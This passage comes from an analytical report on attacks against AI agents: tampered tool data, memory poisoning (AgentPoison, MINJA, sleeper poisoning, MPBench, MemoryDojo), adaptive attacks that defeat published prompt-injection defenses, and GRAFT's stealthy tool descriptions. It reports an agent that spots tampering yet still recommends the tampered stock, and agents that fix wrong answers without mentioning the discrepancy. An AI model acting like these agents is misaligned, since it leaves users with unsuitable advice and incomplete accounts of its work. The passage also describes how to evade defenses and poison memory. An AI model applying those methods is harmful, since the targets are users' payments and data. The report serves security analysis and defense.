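The researchers next compared the tool data with what the model had learned in training. On one leading model, this check flagged the previously unnoticed manipulation in 99 to 100 percent of turns. But "the agent identifies the tampering and recommends it anyway", the researchers wrote, and its advice was no more suitable overall than before.

Agents can also reach the correct answer without mentioning a discrepancy. Human reviewers examined 77 ToxicBench runs in which the proxy had altered a result. In 60 of them the agent gave the correct answer after a further check, but only one final answer mentioned a discrepancy. Most of these runs came from set-ups with a second attempt, and an agent that starts over can replace a wrong answer with a right one without learning that the first was wrong.

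An agent that notices false data recovers only if the correct information is available and determines its final decision. In the experiment with the public tables, agents recovered almost every time when the new result was true and never when it was false, so recovery depended on the evidence they received. In the financial study, the model could evidently recognize the false risk scores, but this didn't change its recommendations. Better detection would not have helped, because detection was already close to perfect.

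A company can check an agent's actions instead of relying on the agent's judgment. *Sell Me This Stock* recommends checking each recommendation's suitability against a data source that the agent can't influence. Ordinary software could look up a stock's risk in that source and remove the stock if it exceeds the investor's limit, whether or not the agent noticed anything odd. Mellafe Zuvic's list of verified accounts provides the same kind of check for payments.

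If no such source exists, the agent can only stop, which can leave many tasks unfinished. Tao and Yin tested an agent that declined to answer when two attempts disagreed. On 20 numerical tasks with altered results, it never adopted a false answer without checking, but it completed only 35 percent of the tasks. With true results it completed 65 percent, compared with 95 percent for an agent that rechecked about half of its tasks at random. An analyst might find that many refusals intolerable, but an accounts department might accept them for changes of bank details, since a delayed payment usually costs less than one sent to a fraudster.

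## Whether memory poisoning is more than delayed prompt injection

In the experiments on false documents and tool results, the false material was still in the context window when the agent went wrong. With persistent memory, an email can mislead an agent even after it has left the context window, because a note based on it can remain in memory.

Researchers disagree about how much memory poisoning differs from prompt injection. *MemLineage* calls indirect prompt injection the foundational threat model from which attacks on memory descend, which suggests that memory mainly adds a delay. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues call memory poisoning "fundamentally different from prompt injection", because an agent may store a false statement that contains no command.

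### Writing, retrieval and use

A poisoned entry does harm only if the agent writes it, retrieves it in a later session and then acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measure these steps separately. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of three rates:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

In the stored-note case, the fraud works only if the accounts agent saves the email's claim that the supplier has changed banks, finds the note when it prepares Monday's payment, and uses the account number in it. If each step happened half the time, the fraud would succeed once in eight attempts. Published success rates often measure only one or two of these steps, so a figure above 95 percent may mean only that the agent saved the note.

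### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels for writing to memory by what starts the write and what determines its content. The simplest is an explicit command, where text in the context window tells the agent to remember something and the agent stores it. Developers intend such commands to come from the user, but a sentence in a web page can have the same effect if the model mistakes it for a request.

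Another channel is a standing policy in the system prompt, such as an instruction to save relevant or important information. The model judges whether each thing it reads qualifies. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has used wording like this. The accounts agent's note about the supplier's bank would get into memory this way, because a helpful assistant would save new bank details.

Compaction is the third channel. When the context window fills up or a session ends, the model writes a summary that can go into memory. An attacker can make a document long enough to trigger compaction while the malicious text is still in the window. The attacker can also repeat a claim in several wordings, since the summarizing model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance.

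Finally, some agents save the steps of a completed task for reuse. After an unfamiliar task, HERMES, an agent from the company Nous Research, can write the steps down as a skill and load it for similar tasks. If a planted file led the agent to fetch its settings from the attacker's server, that step becomes part of the skill. Each later run that finishes without an error then counts as evidence that the skill works, and revisions build on the compromised version.

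An attacker has to tell the agent to store something only when using the explicit command. In the other channels, the model decides what is worth keeping, so it may store a plausible statement without being told to.

### An attacker who can edit the store

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), an early attack, assumed that the attacker could insert records into the agent's memory without going through the agent, for example because an outside company hosted the memory. It also assumed that the attacker could study the embedder, the program that converts text into vectors for the search, and that the victim's request would contain a phrase chosen by the attacker, called the trigger.

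The trigger's main job is to control retrieval. Chen and colleagues searched for a trigger *x* that minimizes

−*D*ₒᵤₜ(*x*) + *λD*ᵢₙ(*x*)

*D*ₒᵤₜ is the average distance between requests containing the trigger and the centers of the clusters that ordinary requests form. *D*ᵢₙ is the average distance of the triggered requests from their own mean, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. A good trigger therefore moves every triggered request into a small, remote region where the nearest records are the attacker's. Further conditions keep the text readable and make the model likely to take the action the attacker wants. Requests without the trigger stay among the ordinary records, so other users notice nothing.

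The researchers tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital-records agent, planting 2 to 20 records in stores of 700 to 23,000. On average, the search returned only planted records for 81 percent of triggered requests. The final harm, such as a collision, followed in 63 percent. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80 percent, which matches the retrieval figure but overstates how often the harm occurred. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point.

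These results show how little poisoned material an attacker needs once they can place it and predict the request. But most attackers who can edit a company's memory store have already broken into something, and few can choose how someone else words a request.

### An attacker who is an ordinary user

Dong, Xu and colleagues removed both assumptions in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). In their attack, called MINJA, the attacker only sends requests and reads the replies. The agent saves each request with its own reasoning and retrieves the most similar past cases as worked examples. The attack requires all users to share one memory, as colleagues in a hospital might.

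Suppose the attacker wants clinicians who ask about patient A to receive patient B's data. He can't write the false record himself, so he gets the agent to write it by asking a normal question about A and adding the claim that A's records are now kept under B's number. The agent repeats the claim as the first step of its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the exchange to memory.

He then asks again with a slightly shorter claim. The agent retrieves its own earlier answers as examples, so it makes the substitution with less prompting. After several rounds, his request no longer includes the claim. The memory now holds an ordinary question about A, paired with reasoning that leads to B. The agent will retrieve this record when a clinician asks a similar question.

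Across three kinds of agent, an average of 98 percent of the attacker's requests produced the intended record, and 77 percent of the victims' later questions led to the false reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57 percent on MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, to 99 percent for a shopping agent. Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to screen the requests. When told to look for one patient's data being assigned to another, it caught 131 of the 135 attack requests on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. When given a general warning about risk, it caught 53 of the shopping requests but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests about MIMIC-III.

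A company could give each user a separate memory. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could still take over a victim's account, but that would be a conventional intrusion.

### Competition from honest memories

The ordinary requests in Dong and colleagues' main tests had nothing to do with the victim, so few correct records competed with the planted ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent whose memory already held six correct records, two of them about the victim. The table gives the percentage of attacks that led the agent to use the wrong patient's number.

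| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per request | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62 | 53 |
| Six correct records | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38 | 27 |

Six correct records stopped nearly all the attacks when the agent retrieved three records at a time. With GPT-4o-mini, the correct records about the victim resembled the question more closely than the planted ones did, so the agent retrieved them instead. When it retrieved ten records, the planted ones were among them again. The Llama agent still accepted almost all the planted material, but it followed the correct examples. The tests in the last two rows used four attack requests instead of two, a change that had made little difference when the agent retrieved three records.

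The drop probably exaggerates the protection. Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients on two small, older models. Their agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, whereas Dong and colleagues mostly compared meanings with an embedder. Edit distance penalizes any extra words in the attacker's request. Sunil and colleagues' attack was also weaker than that of Dong and colleagues, who sent 15 attack requests per victim and shortened the false claim until nothing was left of it.

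Dong and colleagues' own figures support a more limited conclusion. When they raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 69 to 31 percent. It stayed above 80 percent on a second hospital database and the shopping site. They suggest the rate fell on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and similar across patients, which makes a planted record harder to retrieve.

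Sunil and colleagues infer that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison this way. That follows only if enough of those records resemble the victim's question. For the accounts agent, three years of notes about paying one supplier would offer some protection against a false note about that supplier, but little against a false note about a supplier the firm added last month.

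### An attacker who only supplies a document

Many assistants keep a separate memory for each user, and a stranger can't send them requests but may still be able to get an assistant to read a document. Pulipaka and colleagues studied this kind of attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning. Their attacker doesn't know what is in the memory, can't alter it directly and plays no part in later conversations.

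His document contains a false memory about the user, such as that she prefers a certain brand or wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. He surrounds it with a reusable pattern of instructions meant to make the assistant save the claim as though it had come from her. To find a pattern that worked, the researchers had one language model propose versions and a second explain why they failed. They could also reword the false memory to bring its vector closer to those of questions the user might later ask.

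The tests covered 700 combinations of false memories and documents, including news articles, legal filings and code. When the assistant controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 percent of the false memories about preferences and behavior, and 92 percent of those meant to cause a later action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64 percent and 6.5 percent, respectively. An earlier method, which put the claim in an invented user review, succeeded against GPT-5.5 at most 4 percent of the time.

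The surrounding software mattered too. Every model had lower write rates when a separate program read the conversation and decided what to keep, as in some products. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini.

Whether a stored memory had any effect depended mostly on what the user asked next. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it selected the false one for 90 to 98 percent of related requests and 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. Across all three steps, the attack changed the assistant's behavior in 41 to 74 percent of related conversations, depending on the model, and caused the attacker's action in 3 to 66 percent of related agent tasks. The lowest agent-task rate was presumably for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored such memories. For unrelated requests, the attack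 succeeded in at most 1 percent of conversations and 5 percent of agent tasks.

An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask about, and the higher rates apply only when he guesses correctly. Guessing isn't hard when the target is the accounts agent, which pays suppliers every week. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the public web versions of the products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. These attempts confirm that the write step works outside a simulation, but they are weak evidence of how often it works overall, because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked.

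### The same false fact in two agents

These attacks all included some wording meant to steer the agent. To compare them with attacks that only state a falsehood, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases. They ran it on OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In each case, the agent does a task that exposes it to planted content, and a judge model checks whether the attacker's message is in memory. If it is, the researchers ask the agent a related question in a new session to see whether the entry affects it.

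The published rates cover writing to memory and later influence separately. Multiplying them gives the share of cases in which the whole attack works, shown in the table's two "whole attack" columns. All figures are percentages.

| Planted content | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence | OpenClaw: whole attack | HERMES: written | HERMES: later influence | HERMES: whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
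| A command to remember something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| A command that takes effect when the user says "yes" | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| A claim repeated until compaction | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| A false fact with no instruction | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| An invented record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
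| A step slipped into a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

In the second row, the document tells the agent to save something if the user agrees. The agent summarizes the document and makes the user an offer that seems harmless. She answers "yes", and the agent takes that as permission to save it.

A false fact succeeded about 55 times as often on HERMES as on OpenClaw, although both agents used the same model. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that planted text can easily reach. It also copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a false entry is present whether or not it is relevant. OpenClaw sees a stored entry only if it calls a search tool. HERMES saved false facts more often and was more influenced by them later, and these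 two effects contributed about equally to the difference.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent remember also make it easier to poison. That is plausible, but comparing two agents that differ in several respects can't show how much each feature contributes. The OpenClaw figure also rests on only about three successes, half a percent of the 600 cases of this type.

MPBench also simplifies real use. For email, web pages and Slack messages, the software gave the agent the planted text in a block labeled untrusted, which may have made the agents more careful than they would be with an ordinary tool result. The later question was always related to the planted entry, which may have made the attacks succeed more often than they would in real use. The rates are better for comparing attacks and agents than for predicting losses.

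### What detectors catch

Dash and colleagues divide these attacks into strong-signal and weak-signal types. A strong-signal attack plants content with a pattern that a program could recognize in the raw text, such as a command to remember something. A weak-signal attack plants content that reads as legitimate, and the agent stores it because it seems useful. One example is a network guide that says staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain web address, which belongs to the attacker.

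They ran four existing prompt-injection detectors on both kinds of attack. The best, PromptArmor, examines text with a 70-billion-parameter model. It caught 84 percent of strong-signal attacks and 43 percent of weak-signal ones, and raised false alarms on 1 percent of harmless content. PIGuard, a much smaller detector, caught 52 and 18 percent. The other two flagged about half of the harmless content, too much for practical use.

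Training on examples of memory poisoning didn't solve the problem. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 18 to 47 percent for weak-signal attacks but fell from 52 to 48 percent for strong-signal ones, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3 to 5.3 percent. An adapted version of PromptArmor caught fewer attacks overall than the original. This is probably because a detector can't tell from the text of the network guide whether the address belongs to the company, just as it can't tell from text alone whether an account number belongs to the supplier.

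The comparison has some weaknesses. The percentages for PromptArmor are consistent with a sample of 300 cases, not the full benchmark. The two categories also aren't clearly separated, because Dash and colleagues count repeated claims as strong-signal attacks even though they wrote some in the document's ordinary voice. Still, before retraining, all four detectors did much worse on weak-signal attacks, so the gap isn't specific to one product.

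### One planted instruction over many tasks

MPBench checks one later session, while *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows planted instructions through 155 sequences of tasks, each up to 60 sessions long. It usually adds the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session, then lets the agent continue with ordinary work. The text might tell the agent to send a small payment or an email, and *MemoryDojo* counts the later tasks in which the agent does so.

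The comparison included five open-source memory systems, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. The table covers the 93 sequences that stayed within one type of work, such as banking or travel. Retrieval rates and use rates are for the plain version of the attacker's text, and all figures are percentages.

| Memory system | What it mainly stores | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Use when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimized text |
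|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | Core notes that are always visible, plus searchable history | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from each session | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records of sessions | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

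The retrieval rate multiplied by the use rate gives the share of later tasks affected. This is 0.21 for A-MEM (0.898 × 0.234) and 0.078 for Graphiti (0.334 × 0.232). Their use rates are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from retrieval.

Graphiti stored the attacker's text in 98 percent of runs, but its search returns short statements about how things are related. In a banking run that the researchers inspected, those statements left out the attacker's instruction. Memora's search, by contrast, may find a harmless fact and then add the full record linked to it, including the attacker's text. A filter that checked only the direct search results would miss that text.

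For the optimized version, a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, repeatedly rewrote the text using a description of the memory system and reports on how earlier versions had performed in separate practice tasks. With A-MEM, this hardly changed the retrieval rate but raised the use rate from 23 to 47 percent. With Letta, the use rate rose from 24 to 64 percent.

The attacker's text also spread. An agent that retrieves a planted instruction and follows it may save a record of what it did, which becomes another poisoned entry. With the plain text, 18 to 40 percent of poisoned retrievals, depending on the system, included an entry that the agent had created or rewritten after the first session. With the optimized text, the range was 37 to 63 percent. Deleting the original note would often leave other poisoned entries behind. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries pointing the same way may look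 like an established practice, although they didn't test this separately.

These tests started with an empty memory. To test the effect of a fuller memory, the researchers ran 31 sequences that mixed all four types of work, with and without an existing history. The history averaged 48 harmless conversations and about 500 messages.

| Memory system | Retrieved, no history | Retrieved, with history | Tasks affected, no history | Tasks affected, with history |
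|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 | 38.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 74.4 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

A long harmless history reduced the share of affected tasks by more than a third in every system, and to zero in Letta. The researchers suggest that Letta's existing notes influence what it promotes to its always-visible core, so the attacker's text seldom got there. The results agree with those of the small hospital study, but come from newer models and retrieval methods closer to those in use. In both studies, honest memories protected the agent by competing with the attacker's for retrieval.

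A low success rate per task can still add up over many tasks. With Memora, 5 percent of later tasks were affected when there was a history, but 45 percent of the sequences included at least one affected task. If an agent makes payments every day, a planted instruction has many chances to work, and the attacker may need only one success.

### Where the comparison with prompt injection breaks down

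Much of this evidence favors the view that memory poisoning is just delayed prompt injection. Yang et al. and Pulipaka et al. both planted instructions, and 1,800 of MPBench's 3,240 cases count as strong-signal attacks. A model that never followed instructions in documents would not save most of these to memory, and the usual defenses against prompt injection help at this step. When Pulipaka et al. marked external text as untrusted and told the assistant not to form memories from it, GPT-5.5's write rate for false preferences fell from 99.8 to 1.8 percent. DeepSeek V4-Pro's fell only from 96 to 68 percent, so the effectiveness of this defense depends heavily on the model.

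But the text that reaches the later session may no longer be an instruction. In sleeper poisoning, the document contains an instruction to save a memory, and the saved entry only describes a false user preference. A model that reads the entry later can take it as evidence of what the user wants and act on it while following only the user's instructions. A detector that looks for planted commands will find none in the entry.

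Storage can also raise the authority of the attacker's text, which a delay alone would not do. HERMES copies stored memories into the system prompt, so a sentence from a web page can move from the lowest rank in OpenAI's hierarchy to the highest. Training a model to follow the hierarchy more strictly could then make the attack more effective.

An attack designed for memory also behaves differently from one designed for immediate use. In all of Yang and colleagues' five systems, the plain text caused the attacker's action more often in the session where the agent first read it than in an average later task, while the optimized text caused it more often in later tasks. With Graphiti, the optimized text worked immediately in 4 percent of runs and in 9 percent of later tasks. The plain text worked immediately in 23 percent of runs, so a security team that tested only the first session would have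 concluded that the optimized text was less dangerous.

Some attacks leave no single hostile entry to find. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, which leads an agent through several tasks whose stored experiences are each harmless alone but cause harm in combination. *MemPoison* (2026) uses ordinary-looking conversation to plant an entry meant to stay inactive until a request contains a trigger. That is closer to a delayed injection, although a reviewer who tested the memory with normal requests would see nothing wrong.

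A supporter of the simpler view could answer that the remaining cases aren't new either. A false fact in memory resembles a false document in an archive, since in either case the agent must retrieve the falsehood and believe it. This is largely right, and it weakens Dash and colleagues' claim of a fundamental difference. Prompt-injection detectors miss MPBench attacks most often when those attacks state falsehoods, and they would struggle with the same falsehoods in a document that the agent read and used at once.

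Memory poisoning differs from planting a false document because the agent writes the memory entry itself. The entry is in the agent's own words, so it may not show where the information came from, as an archived letter would. The term "delayed prompt injection" therefore describes fairly well how many poisoned entries get written, but not how they work afterwards.

The accounts agent's note doesn't fit the description of delayed prompt injection even at the start, because the email contained a claim but no instruction. If the agent had noted that the new account number came from an unverified email, it would have had a reason on Monday to check the number before paying.

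## Whether trained models and filters hold up

A planted instruction does no harm if the model ignores it or a detector catches it first. Developers now publish figures on how often their models resist such instructions, and the best models of late 2026 do far better than most models in the experiments described so far. These figures cover only planted instructions, so they don't show whether an agent would question a false account number from a lookup service.

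### The developers' own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these contests, which the firm designed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without its user noticing. They tested 13 models, and every model failed at least once. This is weaker evidence of vulnerability than it seems, because with about 21,000 attempts per model on average, even a model that obeyed one planted instruction in 10,000 would have had an 88 percent chance of failing at least once.

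The success rates on the benchmark are more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests. The attacks targeted agents that write code, operate a computer or use other tools, and counted as successful if they led to harm such as data theft or an unauthorized payment. Anthropic's figures come from its system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The table gives the percentage chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

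| Model | Published by | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0 |

The last two rows are for the same model, so the companies probably used different attacks or settings. The gap between Opus 5 and Astra is therefore uncertain, although both clearly improve on their predecessors.

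Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also says the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow at least some malicious instructions. No comparable figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon seems to be public. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page of benchmark results, lists success rates on a different test of 29.6 percent for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

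The attacks in OpenAI's Gray Swan test date from April 2026 or earlier, so their writers could not have adapted them to Astra, which came out in September. OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it uses in training. When GPT-Red planted attacks in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the time, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold against GPT-Red but only about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests measure success differently, but the contrast suggests that some of the improvement is specific to the kind of attack used in Astra's training.

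In another test, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a message board where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The company repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Opus 5 appears to have narrowed this gap. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, this result would be consistent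 with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

Many academic papers measure resistance with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools, such as an email account, a Slack workspace and a bank account. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask the agent to reschedule a meeting, while a tool result contains an instruction to delete a file. When the agent stops, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Checking both shows when a defense blocks attacks only by stopping the agent from acting.

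AgentDojo lets researchers write their own attacks, but it also comes with ready-made ones, and a defense can look good simply because it stops those. If a defense blocks 99 of 100 known attacks, its reported attack success rate is 1 percent, but an attacker who finds the one that works will use it every time. A firm's risk depends on the best attack someone can find, which the benchmark's average over a list doesn't measure. Known attacks also become less useful as tests over time, since developers can train a model or a detector on them.

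Google reached a similar view while testing its Gemini models. Its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says that weak attacks "do little to inform us" of how susceptible a system is. In one of the company's methods, an attacking model suggests a text, receives a probability score from the target and revises it. The final text has to extract private information from many different conversations, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had said.

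SecurityWeek reports that one such adaptive attack, in an email scenario, succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on examples of planted instructions. Both models are now old, but the results show that training can help a good deal and still leave an adaptive attacker with better than even odds.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

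*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the broadest test of this kind. The researchers attacked 12 published defenses, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Their attacks all repeat a loop in which the attacker proposes several texts, tries them on the defended system, keeps the most promising and uses the results to write better ones. The researchers ran this loop with a language model that rewrote the best texts, with a model that learned from rewards, and with a method that uses the target's internal calculations. For each defense, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

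The table shows the results for eight of the prompt-injection defenses, in percent.

| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | Above 90 for each |
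| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The tasks and tools were the same, so the change in success rate came from the attacks.

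These defenses failed because many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as something the user's own task required, such as a credential check before the agent could post a message. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against such a text, because the agent treats the attacker's action as part of that request. Such texts are also hard for detectors to flag, since ordinary workplace messages often describe required steps. PIGuard, which performed best here, also missed most of the memory-poisoning attacks in MPBench.

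MELON records the agent's tool calls, then runs the agent again, asking it only to summarize the tool results. If the second run makes one of the same calls, MELON treats that call as coming from the tool results and not from the user. Attackers who knew this told the agent to ignore their instruction when it was only summarizing, so the second run did not repeat the call that would have exposed the attack.

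People did better than the automated search on a selected group of scenarios. The search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one person broke every scenario. The comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them were trying and only one had to succeed in each scenario. But it also resembles what happens with a popular product, which many attackers can try to break.

The researchers tested their attacks under generous conditions, with no tight limit on computing power. Against detectors, their automated search also used a confidence score that a real attacker often wouldn't have. They note that attack success rates for different defenses aren't comparable, because the original papers used different tests. But they checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors in automatic scoring can't explain the results. A near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is therefore very little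 evidence of how a defense would fare against someone who studies it.

### Tool descriptions that pass every scanner

A more recent attack targets tool descriptions. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls the description of a tool the agent can use, though the tool's code need not be malicious. The attacker wants the agent to choose this tool and set one of its arguments, such as a file path or a recipient, to a particular value.

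Their program, GRAFT, starts with a harmless tool description and has a language model invent ten possible user requests. It blanks out the five words in the description most closely connected, by grammar and meaning, to the argument the attacker wants to control. The language model then fills the gaps so that the text suggests the attacker's value. GRAFT tries the new description on an agent and revises the wording based on whether the agent picked the intended tool and value, without consulting a detector at any stage.

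GRAFT's descriptions read like documentation. They average 70 tokens, contain few commands, and present the attacker's value as the tool's normal setting. Older attacks instead order the agent to disregard its user.

Dai and colleagues tested the attack GRAFT on 16 cases from MSB, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It succeeded 95 percent of the time, averaged over eight models, and in every case against the two models specially trained to resist prompt injection. They also tested five detectors, including commercial scanners from Cisco and Snyk. The detectors flagged none of GRAFT's descriptions, though they flagged every description from three older attacks that use stock phrases.

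The 95 percent figure is the best of three results. Over six models, GRAFT averaged 82 percent on a set of 18 cases and 64 percent on a set of 75. In the largest set, the user's request named a specific value, such as the file to read, and the attack had to replace it. Requests in the other sets were easier to attack because they left the value open, as the clerk's request to pay the invoices does.

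*Climbing the Hill* (2026) presents a competing method that trains an attacking model on a curriculum of tasks. One version of that attacker averaged 73 percent on the MSB cases, but its descriptions ran to about 800 tokens. When Dai and colleagues limited its descriptions to roughly the length of GRAFT's, its success rate fell to 46 percent. A length limit on descriptions, which some providers already enforce, is therefore a simple defense against some attacks but not against GRAFT.

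Another detector, DataSentinel, flagged 86 to 100 percent of harmless tool descriptions, and Dai and colleagues left it out of the main tests. They suggest it failed because harmless descriptions are often worded as instructions, for example to execute an SQL statement. Tool descriptions are meant to tell the agent how to act, so a filter can't separate harmless descriptions from malicious ones by looking for instructions.

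Training on GRAFT's own output helped more. GRAFT's success rate against one model fell from 84 to 38 percent, and the rates for nine other attacks fell to 33 percent or less, although this training included none of them. But the model's score for choosing tools for ordinary requests also fell, from 93 to 78 percent.

The study is a limited guide to the leading products. It tested only open-weight models and GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's less capable models, and did not include Astra or Opus 5. The attacker also has to get a user to connect the tool.

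### A small chance, repeated

Even a model that resists 99 percent of attacks gives a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 1 percent, the formula gives a 9.6 percent chance of at least one success after 10 attempts and 63 percent after 100. The 1 percent figure is realistic, since Anthropic reported it for an earlier test against an adaptive attacker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a meaningful risk. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 percent per attempt, the chance is 18 percent after 100 attempts.

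Published figures show that real attempts aren't independent. The next table compares measured rates with those calculated with the formula from the rate for one attempt, all as percentages. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
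| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 63.0 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8 | 200 | 78.6 | Nearly 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The predictions in the last two rows are rough because of rounding, but every measured rate is below its prediction, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeed in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99, the average success rate is 1 percent after one attempt and still 1 percent after 100. If each attempt instead had a 1 percent chance of succeeding in every scenario, attacks would succeed in about 63 of the 100 scenarios within 100 attempts. Actual systems lie somewhere between these extremes.

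This is only partly reassuring to the owner of a single agent, who can't tell from the average whether that agent is among the vulnerable ones. If it is, one attempt may be enough to mislead it.

Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, as in the adaptive attacks on the 12 defenses. An attacker can also rehearse on a private copy of the same product, where the victim sees none of the failures. GRAFT needed to test roughly 800 candidate descriptions per case, all before any victim would have seen the final one. A text that works on one firm's agent will probably also work on others that use the same model and software.

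### What a lower rate buys

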